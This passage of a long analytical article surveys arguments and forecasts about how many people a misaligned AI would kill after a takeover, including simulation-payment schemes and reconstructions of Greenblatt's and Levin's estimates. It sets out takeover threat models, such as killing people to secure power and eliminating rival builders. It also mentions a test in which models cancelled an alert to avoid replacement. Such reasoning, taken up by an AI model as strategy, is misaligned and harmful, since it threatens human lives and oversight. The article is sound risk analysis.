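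2. To pass the test, the AI must prevent anyone from building another dangerous AI and otherwise leave people unharmed. It must also change its own code so that it lets humans live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It has to do this before it becomes capable enough to find out whether its world is real.
3. If the AI passes, the humans reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe. If it fails, they stop it, and the most it can expect is a server to run on.

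Now consider an AI that has taken over the real Earth and wants as many planets as possible. Let *p* be the probability it gives to being in one of these simulations. By sparing humans, it gains ten planets if it is in a simulation and loses one if it is not. It comes out ahead if

10 × *p* > 1 × (1 − *p*)

which holds whenever *p* is above 1/11, or about 9%. The AI spares the humans, changes its code and sets off to conquer the universe. As its territory grows and nobody reveals a simulation, it becomes more and more confident that its world is real, but by then it can no longer harm the people on Earth. Nobody ever pays it. The humans live because it could not rule out a payment when it had to choose.

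The ten planets are only an illustration. The AI would lose more than ten billion stars from a month's delay, so ten planets would not tempt it unless it was almost certain it was in a simulation. Matolcsi would therefore raise the payment to well above what the AI expects to lose. He puts the loss from a year's delay at no more than one hundred-millionth of reachable resources, which is higher than Ord's figure because aliens might take some of the territory in the meantime. He believes enough people would contribute to cover payments of this size.

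#### Which survivors the test would produce

Matolcsi would give the full ten planets if the AI left people alone in their bodies on Earth, minus a deduction in proportion to how many it killed while taking over. He would give two planets if the AI permanently left some smaller population alive and free, or if it killed everyone physically but ran them as uploads with experiences like those of the originals.

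This scale rewards the AI more for sparing people in their bodies, but the AI might still upload them. Suppose it values the full payment, after allowing for its doubts, at ten trillionths of its resources. Uploading everyone would earn it two trillionths and use up about one. Sparing people in their bodies would earn it ten trillionths but lose it about 17 through a month's delay, so it would choose uploads. It would spare people in their bodies only if it valued the full payment at more than about 20 trillionths.

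#### Reasons the AI might ignore the test

Soares asks why the owners of a simulation would reward an AI for mercy rather than for pursuing its own goals efficiently or making corkscrews. Matolcsi replies that an AI would consider who had a reason to simulate Earth just before a takeover, and that humanity's descendants are the most obvious candidates. He accepts that the plan would fail if the AI thought of many other candidates about equally likely.

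One of those candidates is the AI itself. A commenter pointed out that a victorious AI could run its own simulations that reward young AIs for ignoring humans, and that it would usually have far more resources than the humans. Matolcsi answered that running simulations takes few resources compared with rewarding the AIs inside them. Some humans would give up ten planets to save one, but an AI that valued every planet equally would not, so it would find it hard to offer larger rewards than they would.

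Greenblatt and Soares both said that the number of simulations makes no difference to an AI that cares about all of reality. It would respond the same way to a million simulations backed by ten planets each as to one accurate prediction backed by ten million planets. Matolcsi agreed about such an AI. He would still run the simulations, because the first AI to take over might reason less well and might be swayed more by the thought that it was probably in a simulation. An AI might also dismiss the whole idea, as many shrewd people would refuse to give up a real planet for one promised by simulators they had never seen.

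Some AIs might want things that no decent trading partner would provide in exchange for human survival. Matolcsi would not give ten planets to an AI that meant to fill them with suffering, but he would look for a compromise. For example, if an AI loved fox-hunting, he might offer it thirty planets stocked with robot foxes that feel nothing.

Soares later withdrew part of his case while he and Matolcsi were trying to agree on the terms of a bet. He had argued that payers would waste most of their payments because they could not tell which of the AIs they could imagine actually existed. Matolcsi persuaded him that payers could watch for civilisations in their own territory that were about to lose control of an AI.

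But Soares concluded that this made the simulation unnecessary. The watchers could introduce themselves, buy the makers from the AI for one star and give the makers a second star, instead of hiding and later giving the AI two stars for having given its makers one. This would be a sale to aliens with the same result. He conceded that the share of aliens who would buy humans because of something like a contract, rather than on a whim, is not vanishingly small. On his account, the AI would have a reason to keep copies of humans for sale, rather than to leave humans on Earth as in Matolcsi's account.

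### When the payment would have to work

Outside parties could also give an AI a reason to harm humans. In the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt mentions that an AI might do this to threaten someone who cares about them, or because another party gave it something in return for carrying out such a threat. He thinks this is unlikely, but the results would probably be worse than death.

A more general weakness, which Greenblatt noted in the comments on Matolcsi's post, is that an AI gives up the most for humans during its takeover and just afterwards, when it may not yet be good at predicting distant parties. If those parties know that the AI's early choices do not depend on theirs, they have no reason to reward those choices. By the time the AI can work out who might reward it, it may have only stored scans of humans left to offer. Matolcsi does not expect the offer of planets to restrain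 an AI that is still fighting for power, because a better chance of winning the whole universe would be worth far more to it.

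## Deaths from the struggle for power itself

An AI that would be content to keep humans once it had won might still kill many of them in order to win. During the struggle, sparing people may lower its chance of getting anything at all, which is a far greater loss than a month's delay. Let *d* be the amount by which killing people raises the AI's chance of gaining or keeping power. With *c* as the cost of keeping them alive and *w* as the most the AI would give up to have them alive, it spares them only if

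*w* > *c* + *d*

Suppose mass killing would raise an AI's chance of victory from 90% to 95% (both figures are invented). The AI would then spare people only if it were willing to give up more than a twentieth of everything it could get to keep them alive. An AI willing to give up only a millionth would kill them, even though it values human survival about 60,000 times more than it values avoiding a month's delay. In the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt similarly thinks that a tiny motive to keep humans alive could prevent deaths from industrial expansion, but that only a large one would do much to prevent killing for power.

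### Why a weaker AI may kill more people

The size of *d* depends mostly on how far the AI is ahead of humanity. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano argued that a weak AI might find killing most humans the easiest way to win. It might have no other way to make sure they were not a threat, or it might threaten people to make them back down and then carry out the threats. However, he thought that even a moderately advanced civilisation could spend much less than a trillionth of its resources to reduce the chance of humanity seriously inconveniencing it to much less than one in a billion. An AI that would give up a millionth of its resources for human survival might therefore kill billions of people if it were weak but spare them if it were strong.

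A commenter on the Redwood Research notes considered killing to ease a takeover by far the most plausible route to total or near-total extinction. An AI only slightly smarter than humanity as a whole would be vulnerable to counter-moves such as a missile launch, sabotage or a competing AI, and killing most people would leave fewer threats to the rest of its plan. The commenter assumed that there would already be enough robots to replace human workers, since an AI that still needed people to run its power stations would harm itself by killing them. On this view, the most dangerous AI is one that can do without human labour but is still vulnerable to human resistance, which resembles the Goldilocks zone of capability that Bales describes.

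Greenblatt agrees that weaker AIs would probably kill a larger fraction of people, but he doubts that killing usually helps. Mass killing could provoke a strong response while humans can still mount one, whereas an AI that waits can keep building up power. He points to *AI 2027*, where the killing comes so late that it barely affects the AI's prospects, and where killing earlier would only have added risk. Sparing people might also help an AI keep human allies for a while. Even where some killing helps, more may not, and Greenblatt asks whether killing 90% of people instead of 30% would improve an AI's odds at all.

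He also finds it relevant that human coups are surprisingly bloodless. Several commenters thought this was a poor comparison, because coup leaders usually need people to rule over. Greenblatt replied that rulers who live off mineral wealth need very few citizens. Another commenter answered that those rulers still need foreign customers, who may impose sanctions after a massacre. An AI that aims to take over the whole world will eventually not need subjects or customers. But plotters also avoid bloodshed because it can turn wavering soldiers and officials against them. An AI that still depended on human cooperation would have the same reason for restraint.

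### Failed attempts and rival AIs

Many people could die before any AI takes control. A participant in the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?* pointed out that the first AI to try to eradicate humanity may be unable to do it. A world that an AI eventually takes over may therefore already have survived a failed attempt. That attempt could have killed many people, even if the AI that later took over was willing to spare everyone.

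Greenblatt argues that mass deaths become more likely if there are many rogue AIs, because only one of them has to benefit. Suppose there are 20, and each has an independent 5% chance of being in a situation where mass killing would help it (again, invented figures):

P(at least one benefits) = 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

A commenter replied that the power of the leading AI matters more than the number of AIs, since nearly any misaligned AI that isn't completely dominant would benefit. If so, the chance is already high with one AI, and adding more makes little difference.

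Rivals also make waiting riskier for an AI. If it expects a competitor to move first, it may prefer a violent plan that could fail to a slow one that a rival could overtake. The gradual build-up of power that Greenblatt describes is therefore easier for an AI with no close competitor. If several AIs did fight, people could die in the fighting as well as from the race for resources that worries Christiano. Peace between the AIs would not necessarily help humans, but conflict between them might not protect humans either. One participant in the 2023 discussion said that colonial powers constantly fought one another, but this did not save the peoples they conquered.

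Greenblatt notes that some measures could reduce these deaths even if they do not prevent a takeover in the long run. If defenders stop nine rogue AIs and the tenth wins, they have still saved the people the first nine would have killed.

### Removing a possible rival

A species that has built one superintelligence might build another, and the second could threaten the first even if humans alone could not. Soares considers this enough reason for an indifferent AI to kill humans, whether or not it wants their resources. He thinks killing them would be easier than leaving them unchecked or monitoring them. If the AI left them unchecked, it would have to make all its infrastructure robust to whatever superintelligence they built next. Monitoring everyone instead would mean detecting and stopping every attempt to build one, while people tried to subvert the monitoring.

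Shulman replied that an AI could police humanity with very few of its resources. The AI society would already use the same intelligence and robots everywhere else, so it would need only some extra copies. He argued that several superintelligent police per human would use little energy compared with the humans' own metabolism, and less than a trillionth of the AI's resources. Even a hundred times the 800 gigawatts that human bodies run on would be 80 terawatts, or about one five-trillionth of the Sun's output.

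An indifferent AI would still not spend resources on policing humans to stop them from building a rival, but an AI with a slight reason to keep humans alive would not have to give up much more to guard against that risk. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* similarly argues that an AI with a strong enough advantage could ensure humanity's survival with few resources, despite any danger humanity might pose later.

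Policing would be harder just after a takeover, before the AI had expanded into space. Humanity uses roughly 20 terawatts, so the 80-terawatt police force would need four times the world's present energy supply. A force that used only as much energy as human bodies do would need about 4% of that supply, but the AI would still have to build the robots. It might need fewer robots if it guarded the data centres and chip factories that people would need to build a rival, instead of watching every person. If it could not do that either, it would have a stronger reason to kill people quickly.

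### Levin's case for nearly none or nearly all

Greenblatt expects many takeovers to kill a large fraction of people but not everyone. Levin disagreed in 2026 in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, a series of LessWrong posts. He expects either relatively few deaths or extinction, with little in between, and gives four reasons.

Levin thinks people are unlikely to die passively as a by-product of industrial growth, because they would resist desperately once they saw that the oceans were about to boil. Either they would defeat the AI before it gained a decisive advantage, or it would exterminate them to end the threat. For people to die only as a by-product, the AI would have to disempower everyone almost instantly. It would also have to care enough about humans to choose a bloodless takeover, which would probably be harder, but too little to avoid killing billions afterwards.

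That combination does seem unlikely, but the opposite order would be much less of a coincidence. An AI might kill billions to win and then keep the survivors because they were no longer a threat and it slightly preferred to have them alive. Greenblatt's estimates imply that this could happen if the AI were willing to give up between about a billionth and a thousandth of its resources for human survival. Levin sees few stable outcomes in which an AI kills billions and finds the rest harmless enough to tolerate indefinitely. But if Shulman is right about policing, a strong AI could make almost any surviving population harmless.

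Levin's second reason is that societies limit damage until their defences fail, after which the damage can become catastrophic. In a pandemic, hospitals and drug production keep deaths low, but deaths can rise more than tenfold if hospitals are overwhelmed and factories shut down. An army can protect civilians from a genocidal enemy, but massacres may follow if the army is defeated. He expects humanity either to detect and defeat a hostile superintelligence early or to lose the armies, hospitals, power grids and supply chains that would have protected it.

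This is a good reason to expect deaths to rise suddenly, but not necessarily to 100%. If a disease kills 0.5% of patients with treatment and ten times as many without it, the death rate without treatment is still only 5%. Genocides have usually left survivors, sometimes because an outside army stopped the killers. Levin could fairly answer that no outside army would remain after a completed AI takeover. The outcome would then depend on whether the AI's goals led it to keep killing, and the failure of human defences does not determine that.

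#### The airliner analogy

Levin also argues that only a narrow range of conditions would lead an AI to kill about half of humanity. He compares this to airliner accidents, the overwhelming majority of which kill nobody. He writes that roughly half of fatal accidents kill everyone on board, and only a small minority kill an intermediate share, such as 35% or 50%. He says this is because only a few combinations of speed and impact angle produce forces that kill about half the passengers. He gives no source for the proportions.

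Even if they are correct, the analogy depends on how similar the danger is for everyone. Suppose crashes are spread evenly along a severity scale from 0 to 100. If the share of passengers killed rises from 1% to 99% between severities of 60 and 65, only 5% of crashes fall within that range. If the same rise happens between 30 and 70, 40% do. A narrow range is plausible for crashes because passengers share one cabin and experience broadly similar forces. Most kinds of violence would affect the world's population much less evenly, because people differ greatly in their distance from likely targets and also differ in their access to food and shelter.

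An AI can also choose when to stop killing, whereas the forces in a crash do not depend on how many passengers have already died. If killing 30% of people gave it secure control, it might have no reason to kill more. The analogy works better when one condition determines everyone's fate, such as whether the AI wants any humans alive or whether it leaves Earth with a breathable atmosphere. Levin reasonably points out that electronics can survive in far more climates than humans can, so large changes to the planet would probably kill everyone who lacked protection.

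He adds that a superintelligence might have far more destructive power than it needed. For millennia nobody could quickly destroy a city centre, but within a few decades of Hiroshima humans could do so tens of thousands of times over. An AI might likewise become able, in theory, to kill trillions of people. The nuclear example supports the claim that an advanced AI could kill everyone, but it is poor evidence that one would, because no country has destroyed a city with nuclear weapons since 1945. Fear of retaliation is part of the reason, and a victorious AI would have little to fear. Even so, whether it killed everyone would depend as much on its goals as on its power.

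#### An AI that does not calculate

Levin's last reason is that a rogue superintelligence may not be the extremely rational agent many analyses assume, one that compares the burden of keeping humans with the galaxies it would lose. He claims that when current AI systems defy humans, they have usually lapsed into a hallucinatory, psychotic or deliberately malicious persona. Similarly, a future system might run a physics experiment whose result upsets its whole understanding of the world, and then set out to kill everyone even at great risk to itself.

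This possibility weakens any argument that humans would survive because an AI would give up little by sparing them, since an AI in this state might not act on its own slight preferences. But Levin cites no specific results for his claim about current systems, and some experiments don't fit it well. In Anthropic's test with the trapped executive, for example, the models that cancelled the emergency alert had an understandable motive, since he was planning to replace them. An erratic AI would probably also find it harder to take over the world. And if its behaviour were truly unpredictable, it might also stop killing people for no good reason.

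#### Intermediate death tolls

Levin's argument for two extremes is partly about whether a takeover happens at all. In most of his nearly bloodless outcomes, humans constrain the AI, defeat it early or align it well enough, so it never completes a takeover. Counting only completed takeovers removes most of the low extreme, which is why he expects about 89% of people to die in a takeover on average, compared with Greenblatt's 50%.

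Greenblatt has described several ways the struggle for power could kill closer to one billion people than eight billion. AI systems and humans might fight a war with weapons of mass destruction, an AI might slaughter people to improve its hold on power slightly, or competing AIs might badly damage the environment even though each would prefer humans to live. For comparison, a war that killed the same fraction of people as the Second World War would now kill about 300 million. Greenblatt said he had low confidence in his estimate, and another participant objected that deaths near one billion seemed a narrow range of outcomes.

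His list is a better guide to the struggle for power than the airliner analogy, because each item gives a reason why the killing might end early. The list does not show how often this would happen. In 2023 Greenblatt wrote that a bloody conflict between AIs and humanity was reasonably likely but unlikely to kill more than 99% of people. He later changed "unlikely" to "unclear".

### Survivors whom the AI spares and survivors it misses

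An AI might leave people alive because it chose to, or because it failed to reach them. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, an article on the AI risk Q&A website AISafety.info, discusses the second possibility. It quotes a participant in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest, who reported that perhaps the most common argument there against extinction by AI was that killing nearly everyone is "incredibly difficult". The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people survived, which is less than one in 1.6 million of a population of eight billion.

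Forecasters pointed out that many people already live in remote and harsh places. Some of them could survive a nuclear or biological attack, and an AI might not pursue them, because they would be no threat unless they began to rebuild civilisation. This is a strong argument against expecting one attack to kill everyone. Even an AI trying to kill everyone would have to find isolated people it knew little about, and each additional death would do less to secure its power.

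AISafety.info argues that an AI in control would not have to kill everyone in one attack. It could expand its industry until Earth was no longer habitable, even if it was no longer trying to kill anyone. A blast affects a limited area, and people can become immune to a disease, but living somewhere remote would give no lasting protection from an economy that kept growing until it ran short of matter and energy in the solar system.

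How long people could survive depends on how fast the AI's economy grew. Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If the AI began with the 20 terawatts that civilisation uses now and drew on sources other than sunlight, such as nuclear fusion, its waste heat would match the absorbed sunlight after about 13 doublings. That would take 13 months if its energy use doubled every month, or 13 years if it doubled every year. Most survivors in the open would probably have died from the heat long before then.

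The difficulty of killing everyone therefore protects humanity mainly against an AI that attacks and then loses, breaks down or stops growing. If an AI destroyed most of civilisation and then failed, a few million people in remote places might recover and regain control of their future. This would not count as a takeover under Redwood Research's definition. If the AI won and kept expanding without caring about humans at all, these people's deaths would only be delayed.

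An AI that had killed 95% of humanity to improve its chance of victory might later spare the 400 million people it had missed. Once they could no longer threaten it, even a slight preference for keeping humans alive, too weak to restrain it during the fighting, could be enough for it to shelter them.

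## Estimates of how often humans survive a takeover

Estimates of how often humans would survive an AI takeover are all personal judgements, and most appear in forum comments that show little or no working. Greenblatt gives the most detail in the Redwood Research notes, where he assigns a figure to each main cause of death. He guesses that a takeover would kill about half of the people now alive on average, with about a 25% chance of killing everyone. Other forecasters put the chance of extinction anywhere from 10% to near-certainty, partly because they define death and takeover differently.

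### Greenblatt's calculation

Greenblatt considers deaths from industrial expansion, from hostile aims (an active wish to kill people) and from the struggle for power.

He begins with industrial expansion. He puts the chance that an AI has at least a small motive to keep humans alive at perhaps 85%, whether because it cares about them or because someone else would reward it. He thinks there is about a 20% chance that such a motive would not be enough. The chance that a small motive exists and is enough is therefore

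0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

which he rounds to 70%.

He also estimates perhaps a 30% chance that the AI has a large motive, worth more than a thousandth of its resources. A large motive would probably overcome obstacles that a small one would not, so he lowers the 20% to about 15%. The chance of an adequate motive is then 0.85 × 0.85, or 72%. If a large motive always overcame the obstacles, the chance would be 0.30 + 0.55 × 0.80, or 74%, so the exact adjustment makes little difference. He raises the estimate slightly to allow for AIs that do not want to expand quickly.

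This leaves about a 25% chance that expansion kills a high fraction of people, which includes a 15% chance that it kills everyone. He estimates that expansion would kill about 30% of people on average:

- Extinction contributes 15 percentage points.
- Another 7 points come from the 10% of takeovers in which expansion kills a high fraction of people but not everyone. About 70% of people must die in these.
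- A further 7 points or so come from the remaining 75% of takeovers, in which expansion kills fewer than one person in ten on average.

Greenblatt gives hostile aims an 8% chance of causing many deaths, including a 4% chance of extinction. He guesses that in takeovers where expansion does not wipe out humanity, the struggle for power kills 25% of people on average and has a 5% chance of killing everyone.

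He does not show how he combined the chances of extinction, but simple addition gives 15 + 4 + 5 = 24%. If the causes are independent, humanity survives only by surviving each of them, so

P(extinction | takeover) = 1 − 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95 ≈ 0.22

Either result is close to the 25% he reports. He then estimates that about 35% of people die in the takeovers that leave survivors, which gives

expected fatalities = 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

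Calculating the odds for one randomly chosen person gives about the same total. That person has about a 71% chance of surviving the expansion and a 75% chance of surviving the struggle. Greenblatt doesn't say what share of people die when hostile aims kill many but not all. If 70% die in that case, as with expansion, the person has a 93% chance of surviving hostile aims. The chance of surviving all three is 0.71 × 0.75 × 0.93, or about 50%, so his figures are consistent with each other.

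His estimates assume that the world is real or, if it is a simulation, that the simulation continues faithfully. He also notes that some of the surviving half might suffer something as bad as death or worse. In a 2026 discussion, he said he imagined most of the deaths happening within a few years of the takeover, while full extinction might take considerably longer. His colleague Buck Shlegeris said in the same discussion that he mostly agreed with the estimate.

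### Which inputs matter most

Greenblatt's 15% chance of extinction from expansion equals the chance that the AI has no motive to keep humans alive. This may be a coincidence, but it matches his view that expansion would kill everyone if the AI had no such motive. If expansion always kills everyone in that case, and his other proportions stay the same, the effect of changing an input is easy to work out.

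The 85% is the input that other people dispute most. In comments on the notes, Greenblatt said there was roughly a 50% chance that an AI would be slightly kind in the relevant sense, and that he thought trade was somewhat more likely to provide a motive. If kindness and trade are independent, trade would have to provide one about 70% of the time to reach his total:

1 − (1 − 0.50) × (1 − 0.70) = 0.85

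In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano wrote that he could see "getting down to 50% here, but not 10%", apparently referring to the chance that an AI cares at all. Someone who accepts his view of kindness but expects nothing from trade should therefore use 50%. One reader of the Redwood Research notes gave kindness and trade together at most 10–15%. He assigned 1% to the AI's own preferences, 1% to payment from humans in other branches of history, and most of the rest to aliens.

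| Change to Greenblatt's inputs | Extinction share | Expected fatalities |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 50% |
| Chance of at least a small motive is 50% | 54% | 71% |
| Chance of at least a small motive is 15% | 86% | 91% |
| Struggle for power kills 50% of people on average, with a 10% chance of killing everyone | 27% | 67% |

The share of takeovers that end in human extinction depends mainly on whether the AI has any reason to keep people alive. A reader who puts the chance of such a motive at 15% comes close to the view of Yudkowsky and Soares, even if they accept the rest of Greenblatt's calculation.

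How deadly the struggle for power is matters more for a person's own chance of survival than for the chance of extinction. Doubling its deadliness adds about 17 percentage points to expected fatalities but only about four to the extinction share. The chance that a small motive falls short has less effect. Raising it from 15% to 30% would increase expected fatalities to about 55% and, on these assumptions, leave the extinction share unchanged.

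One reader thought Greenblatt had made the struggle much too mild, because an AI with enough working robots might start a nuclear war by hacking or by faking messages between people. Greenblatt replied that a large nuclear exchange would probably kill well under half of humanity. He guessed that it would kill fewer than a billion people directly and less than 25% of humanity in all, since he saw no strong argument that nuclear winter would kill far more. The reader accepted that his own information was probably out of date. A war that killed 25% of people in every takeover would be enough to produce Greenblatt's average for deaths in the struggle. His figure therefore allows for considerable violence, but it would be too low if takeovers commonly involved engineered plagues or other weapons that kill most people.

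### Greenblatt's earlier figures

In a 2023 comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Greenblatt gave a 50% chance that a misaligned AI would kill more than 99% of people after taking over, and a two-thirds chance that, if it did, it would kill everyone. These estimates imply about a 33% chance of human extinction after a takeover, and expected deaths of at least about 50% of the population.

He called these probabilities extremely rough and soon lowered them. When someone asked why the first was so high given his own arguments for survival, he replied that he now felt it was more like a third. He later edited the original comment to say that mass death and extinction were notably less likely than he had written. His new figures were perhaps 40% for an AI killing more than half of all people and 20% for it killing more than 99%.

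The edited figures are compatible with a wide range of death tolls. Expected fatalities are lowest if each takeover kills as few people as its class allows, and highest if each kills as many:

lowest: 0.20 × 0.99 + 0.20 × 0.50 ≈ 0.30

highest: 0.20 × 1 + 0.20 × 0.99 + 0.60 × 0.50 ≈ 0.70

The 50% he gave in 2025 is in the middle of this range. But his 2025 figure for extinction is 25%, and the edited comment implies at most 20%, since a takeover that kills everyone also kills more than 99%. Part of the increase may come from his broader definition of death in 2025, which includes uploads that people would object to, though he has said that counting uploads without informed consent as deaths makes little difference to his numbers. He may instead have changed his mind again, and a difference of five points is small for estimates this rough.

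### How Levin reaches 89%

Levin expects either few deaths from superintelligence or the death of nearly everyone. He gives a 29% chance that humanity goes extinct or that only a tiny fraction survives in zoo-like conditions, an 8% chance that superintelligence kills more than 1% but less than 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills less than 1%. Given a takeover, he puts expected fatalities at around 89%.

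He does not show how he got from the three classes to the 89%. The simplest reconstruction treats the first two classes as the takeovers, for a total of 37%. If nearly everyone dies in the first class and half of all people die on average in the second, then

expected fatalities = (0.29 × 1 + 0.08 × 0.5) / (0.29 + 0.08) ≈ 0.89

This matches his figure, which suggests that he counted none of the 63% as takeovers, although other combinations also give 89%. For instance, some of the 8% might be disasters in which AI kills many people without gaining power. But even if everyone in the first class dies and nearly everyone in the second does too, at most about five of the 63 percentage points can be takeovers.

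So Levin's estimate includes almost no bloodless takeovers. He may think an AI would hardly ever seize all power without killing many people. Or he may have counted quiet seizures of power in the 63% because few people died, and then left that whole class out of the calculation. In that case, the 89% excludes bloodless takeovers by definition and measures only how deadly the others are.

The choice has a large effect. If 10 of the 63 points were bloodless takeovers, expected fatalities would fall to 0.33 / 0.47, or about 70%. If 29 were, the figure would be 50%, the same as Greenblatt's. With Greenblatt's other inputs unchanged, expected fatalities would reach 89% only if the struggle for power killed about 83% of people on average instead of 25%.

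Levin describes his estimate as arithmetically closer to that of Yudkowsky and Soares but geometrically closer to Greenblatt's. He is probably comparing the share of people each expects to survive. Levin's 11% is 39 percentage points below Greenblatt's 50%, but the two differ by a factor of only about 4.5. If Yudkowsky and Soares expect 1% to survive, their estimate is 10 points below Levin's but differs from it by a factor of 11.

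On the simplest reconstruction of his numbers, 29 of every 37 takeovers, or 78%, end in either extinction or a tiny captive population. He does not say how the 78% divides between the two, so we can't work out what share he thinks end in extinction.

### Other forecasters

Yudkowsky and Soares are close to certain that everyone would die, as the title of their book implies. In discussion, Soares has been more guarded and wasn't sure he would go above 90%. Responding to Greenblatt's notes, he was sceptical that AIs would sell backups of humans to aliens as often as Greenblatt seemed to expect, but said that most versions of this would involve a step most people would call "death". If that step counts as death, his forecast could fit a future full of revived people.

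Christiano gives a 50% chance of billions of deaths. That includes outcomes in which two billion people die and six billion survive, so it doesn't show how often a takeover would end in extinction. Nesov gives a 10–30% chance that everyone dies if a takeover happens. He thinks the alternative is permanent disempowerment, which implies a 70–90% chance that humans survive without control.

The table compares the estimates. Where a forecaster did not give expected fatalities, the fourth column gives the limits that the estimate implies. For Christiano, these limits are based on taking "billions" to mean at least two billion out of eight billion people.

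| Forecaster and date | Condition | Estimate | Expected fatalities | What counts as death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2023 | AI takeover | About 50% that billions die | 13–63% | No definition given |
| Greenblatt, 2023 | Misaligned AI takeover | 50% that more than 99% die; 33% that everyone dies | At least 50% | Excludes people whom the AI preserves and revives, and people who live out a normal lifespan |
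| Greenblatt, later edit | Misaligned AI takeover | 40% that more than half die; 20% that more than 99% die | 30–70% | As in 2023 |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | Misaligned AI takeover, excluding power gained through honoured deals | 25% that everyone dies within 300 years | 50% | Includes unwanted uploads and drastic changes made without consent |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Someone builds superintelligence | Near-certainty that everyone dies | Close to 100% | For Soares, includes most cases in which aliens buy and revive brain scans |
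| Nesov, in a discussion of the 2025 book | AI takeover | 10–30% that everyone dies | At least 10–30% | No definition given |
| Levin, 2026 | AI takeover | About 78% for extinction or a tiny captive population (inferred) | 89% | Groups a tiny captive population with extinction |

Christiano's estimate is compatible with each of Greenblatt's, and Nesov's range for extinction includes Greenblatt's 25%. This agreement is weak evidence that the numbers are right, because the three have read and answered the same arguments, often in the same threads. Levin and the book predict far more deaths, but Levin's figure could fall considerably if he reclassified some of his 63%.

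A low estimate of survival can refer to an outcome more demanding than survival itself. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (2026) stands by its author's estimate from a year earlier that an unaligned superintelligence would have a 1% chance of sparing humanity. The 1% was for an AI that tries to conquer the universe but spares Earth and all the humans on it. He also described a future in which AI permanently enslaves people, which he said was not "doom per se", so the estimate does not imply a 99% chance of extinction. In explaining the 1%, he considered only whether an AI might keep humans to trade with or to study, and not whether it might care slightly about them or be paid by someone else to spare them.

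### Estimates from historical comparisons

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Freitas-Groff tried to base his estimates on history. He collected reference classes, groups of past events that the arrival of superhuman AI might resemble, and measured how often those events ended badly. The results are priors, or starting probabilities, which a forecaster should adjust using other evidence. He stresses that the work is rough and that many steps depend on his own judgement.

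His main comparison is with the arrival of newly intelligent species. About half of all species of megafauna, or large land animals, died out after humans arrived. But humans may be exceptional, since he knows of no other great ape that has caused extinctions. So he also divides the rate by eight, the number of great ape species, to get about 6%, and by 450, the number of primate species, to get about 0.1%. Because an AI might act faster than humans did, he uses estimates of computing speed to convert its first 10 or 50 years into a longer period of human history.

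For inventions, he faces the problem that none has ever wiped out humanity. He starts with a mathematical assumption, a Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution, which gives extreme probabilities more weight than middling ones, and updates it on the inventions that people have survived. After *n* threatening inventions and no extinction, the estimated chance that the next one causes extinction is

0.5 / (*n* + 1)

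With ten inventions (a number chosen only for illustration), the estimate would be 4.5%. It depends heavily on the starting assumption because there are no past extinctions to learn from.

Freitas-Groff averages the estimates within each class in two ways. An ordinary weighted average gives high estimates a lot of influence. A geometric mean of the odds reduces the influence of one high estimate among many low ones. For example, the ordinary average of 1% and 50% is 25.5%, while the geometric mean of their odds corresponds to about 9%. For each class, the table shows the ordinary average followed by the geometric one, over 50 years.

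| Reference class | Chance of extinction | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Newly intelligent or invasive species | 6.7%; 0.5% | 6.0%; 0.01% (share of resources) |
| Other threats to humanity, such as asteroids | 0.005%; 0.0004% | Not estimated |
| Governments and companies | Not estimated | 20%; 29% (share of resources) |
| Earlier inventions | 3.9%; 2.8% | 14%; 9% (chance of transforming society) |
| Existing AI systems | 0.07%; 0.14% | 31%; 56% (share of the economy) |
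| Product defects | 2.3%; 0.06% | Not estimated |
| All classes, weighted | 3.8%; 0.03% | 16%; 26% |

He reports the bottom row as a mean of about 0.03–4% for human extinction by 2070 and about 16–26% for AI control over current human resources. The ends of each range come from the two ways of averaging, so the ranges don't measure uncertainty. Some of the averages also need correcting. The ordinary average for the share of the economy that AI might take over is given as 30.5%, which is impossible because the lowest estimate that went into it is 34.3%.

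Dividing the average estimate for extinction by the average estimate for control is an unreliable way to find how often a takeover kills everyone. Ordinary averages give about 24%, almost exactly Greenblatt's figure, while geometric averages give about 0.1%, a difference of a factor of nearly 200. There is also a more serious problem with dividing the averages at all.

The extinction figure is a probability, while the control figure is mostly a share of resources. A 20% share could mean that AI is certain to control a fifth of the world's resources, which would not be a takeover, or that there is a one-in-five chance that AI controls everything. The division requires the probability of a takeover, and 20% is that probability only in the second case.

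The figures also come from different events. The extinction average draws on asteroids and defective products, which are not evidence of how often a takeover leaves survivors, while the control average draws on government spending and company assets. Freitas-Groff gives the most weight to the species comparison, which supplies figures for both extinction and control. Dividing the ordinary averages from that comparison gives 112%, and dividing the geometric averages gives more than 3,000%, neither of which can be a probability.

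The study offers modest support for the view that AI could gain a great deal of control without killing everyone. Humans have taken over much of the land without exterminating most other species, and governments control large shares of their economies while their citizens survive. Freitas-Groff concludes that the risk of existential catastrophe should lie between his figures for extinction and control.

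### Which kind of survival

In December 2025, *Quick polls on AGI doom* asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum separate questions about the risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The median answers were a 15% chance that AGI would cause mass loss of life and a 15% chance that it would cause disempowerment without mass loss of life.

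The equal chances are only weak evidence that about half of the bad outcomes involve mass death. Only 12 people answered the first question and between five and seven the second, and medians from different groups can't safely be combined. Both questions were also conditional on AGI, not on a takeover. AGI might kill many people without taking power, or people might gradually hand over their power without anyone seizing it. One respondent gave 15% for mass death and 60% for disempowerment without it, which would make mass death only a fifth of the bad outcomes.

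The polls also included several forms of survival. In one, an AI keeps around a thousand people on a space station forever. In another, it shelters about a thousand in a bunker while its industry overheats Earth, and their descendants later repopulate the planet. In a third, it freezes humans and thaws them once Earth has recovered. Respondents were asked which outcomes they would call doom, but not how likely each one was. A commenter asked whether any serious literature had examined the freezing scenario. He thought such intermediate outcomes were unstable, because people who are powerless, worthless and in the way end up dead.

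No published forecast appears to give separate probabilities for survival in reservations, survival on fixed allotments and later revival. Levin's 29% combines a human zoo with extinction. Nesov's 70–90% covers outcomes ranging from humans living in a virtual world in a tiny part of the universe to humans having a whole galaxy. Neither estimate gives the chance of humans living on a habitable Earth after a takeover.

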